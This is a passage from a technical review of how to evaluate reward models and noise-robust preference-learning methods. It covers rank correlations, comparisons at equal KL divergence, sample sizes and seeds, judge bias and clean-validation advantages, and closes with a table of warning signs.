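Accuracy also predicts policy quality imperfectly when reward models differ only in how many of their training labels were flipped. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten such models and treated each in turn as the true reward when evaluating the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and policies trained with equally accurate reward models could differ considerably. Measuring accuracy on responses from the policy's own model raised the correlation slightly for PPO but lowered it for best-of-n.

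The measured effect of label noise can also depend on the benchmark. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25% of their graded labels at random, accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench but stayed at about 65% on RM-Bench. They ran only their own method on noisy labels, so neither result shows whether that method was more robust than an ordinary reward model.

Better benchmarks may predict policy quality more accurately. *R-Align* (2026) tested a score that checks a reward model's stated reasons as well as its labels. On one dataset, this score correlated at 0.95 with policy quality, while label accuracy alone predicted it only weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its scores track policy quality more closely than those of other benchmarks. Each result comes from the people who designed the benchmark.

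Training a policy tests whether a robust method has helped only if the reward model learned from noisy labels. Duan and colleagues added 10 to 40% label noise when measuring reward accuracy, but trained their policies with a reward model fitted to data without added noise. For one of their two models, they report that the average over eight tests rose from 55.7 to 62.3. However, the eight scores printed for the starting model average 62.1, so the gain is 0.2 points, not 6.6. For the other model, the gain is 7.5 points instead of the reported 12.2, and nearly all of it comes from two of the tests.

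### Comparing policies at equal KL divergence

Suppose plain DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ reaches a KL divergence of 5 and a win rate of 55%, while a robust loss with the same $\beta$ reaches 9 and 60%. If plain DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ also reaches 9 and 60%, lowering $\beta$ gives the same improvement as the robust loss. The IMDb test of the corrected loss lacked this control.

Wen and colleagues would ideally compare methods at the same KL divergence, but they consider it too hard to control, so they use identical training settings instead. This is a weak substitute when the methods use different losses, because the same settings can then produce policies with different KL divergences.

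A more practical approach is to train each method at several values of $\beta$, save checkpoints, and plot quality against KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over a policy's own responses estimates its divergence. If one method's curve lies above the other's, that method achieves higher quality at the same divergence. The peaks also matter, since users only care how good the best policy is.

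### How many prompts and how many seeds

Suppose two policies have win rates near 50% against the same opponent, and researchers test each independently on $n$ prompts. The standard error of the difference between the win rates is $\sqrt{2\times0.25/n}$. For a difference of 3 points to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \frac{4\times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

prompts for each policy. Even then, a true difference of 3 points will pass the threshold only half the time. An 80% chance takes about 4,500. With 80 questions, as in MT-Bench, the difference would have to be 16 points. Using the same prompts for both policies helps if some prompts are easy for both and others hard.

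Showing that a method's lead *grew* by 3 points when noise was added takes twice as many prompts as showing a 3-point lead, because it involves four win rates instead of two. The central claim of papers on robust losses is that the lead grows, but few of them test on enough prompts to detect an increase of this size.

Human checks are usually much smaller. Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers. One expert preferred the new policy by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%, but with 50 pairs, the margin of error on such a lead is about 25 percentage points.

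Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. With five seeds per method, it falls to about 2.5. Gao, Alon and Metzler repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times, and Razin and colleagues ran theirs three times. Each seed should also have a new set of flipped labels, and both methods should train on the same set so that neither gets an easier one.

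### Judges and validation data

A judge trained on the same labels as the policy will score the same mistakes highly. Suppose two policies differ only in that one pads all its answers and the other pads none. If careful readers prefer the concise answer 60% of the time but the training labels favour padding 70% of the time, a judge fitted to those labels gives the padding policy a win rate of 70%, when its true win rate is 40%. A larger judge, such as the one Eisenstein and colleagues used, would only learn the bias more reliably.

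A connection between the measure of quality and the training data can be easy to miss. In the DPO-PRO experiments on UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues apparently took the true preferences from a model that other researchers had trained for the same dataset. Mahadik and colleagues note that agreement between their two judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two measures of quality that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. For open-ended answers, which a program can't check, the best available substitute is blind comparisons by people who did not label the training data.

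Clean validation data give a method an advantage that it won't have in practice. Suppose a researcher flips 40% of the training labels and uses clean pairs to choose $\alpha$ for ROPO or the share of labels that SelectiveRM keeps. A developer with real data would have to choose with equally noisy labels. With 40% flips, differences in accuracy shrink to a fifth of their true size, so a choice that needs 1,000 clean pairs needs about 25,000 noisy ones. If the errors are systematic, the wrong setting may score best on noisy validation labels however many there are. Giving a corrected loss the exact flip rate and filtering by gold reward, as Gao, Alon and Metzler did, are similar advantages.

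The simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* avoids this by corrupting the validation data along with the training data and keeping only the final test set clean. If a method needs some verified labels, the plain baseline should get them too, for example as extra training data.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
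|---|---|---|
| The method leads by as much without added flips as with them | It pushes the policy further, or the baseline has poor settings | Tune plain DPO and compare at equal KL divergence. If plain DPO catches up only by moving further, the stronger push was the cause |
| The score rises as the labels get worse | Chance, or the noise prevents overfitting | Repeat with new seeds and new flips. If the rise persists, see whether stopping earlier on the original labels has the same effect |
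| The reward model matches more held-out labels than the flip rate should allow | The flip rate is overestimated, or the model has learned the annotators' bias | Have experts relabel pairs on which the model and the label agree. Many reversals point to a bias |
| Reward accuracy rises but the policy doesn't improve | The policy's responses all get similar scores, or the policy is overoptimizing | Plot human judgements during training. A flat line suggests similar scores, and a rise followed by a fall suggests overoptimization |
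| The judge reports a gain that people don't see | The judge shares a bias with the labels, or there are too few human comparisons | Collect more human comparisons. If the gap remains, see whether it disappears for answers of equal length |
| The method works with uniform flips but fails with length-dependent ones | It discounts right labels that contradict a learned bias, or its settings suit only uniform flips | Retune it on the new noise, then compare the weights it gives to right and wrong labels |
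| Clean and noisy validation labels favour different settings | There are too few noisy pairs, or their errors are systematic | Add more noisy pairs. If the choices still differ, the errors are probably systematic |
| One or two tests supply most of the average gain | The method improves one skill, or changes only the format of answers | Recalculate the average from the separate scores, then read the answers that changed from wrong to right |
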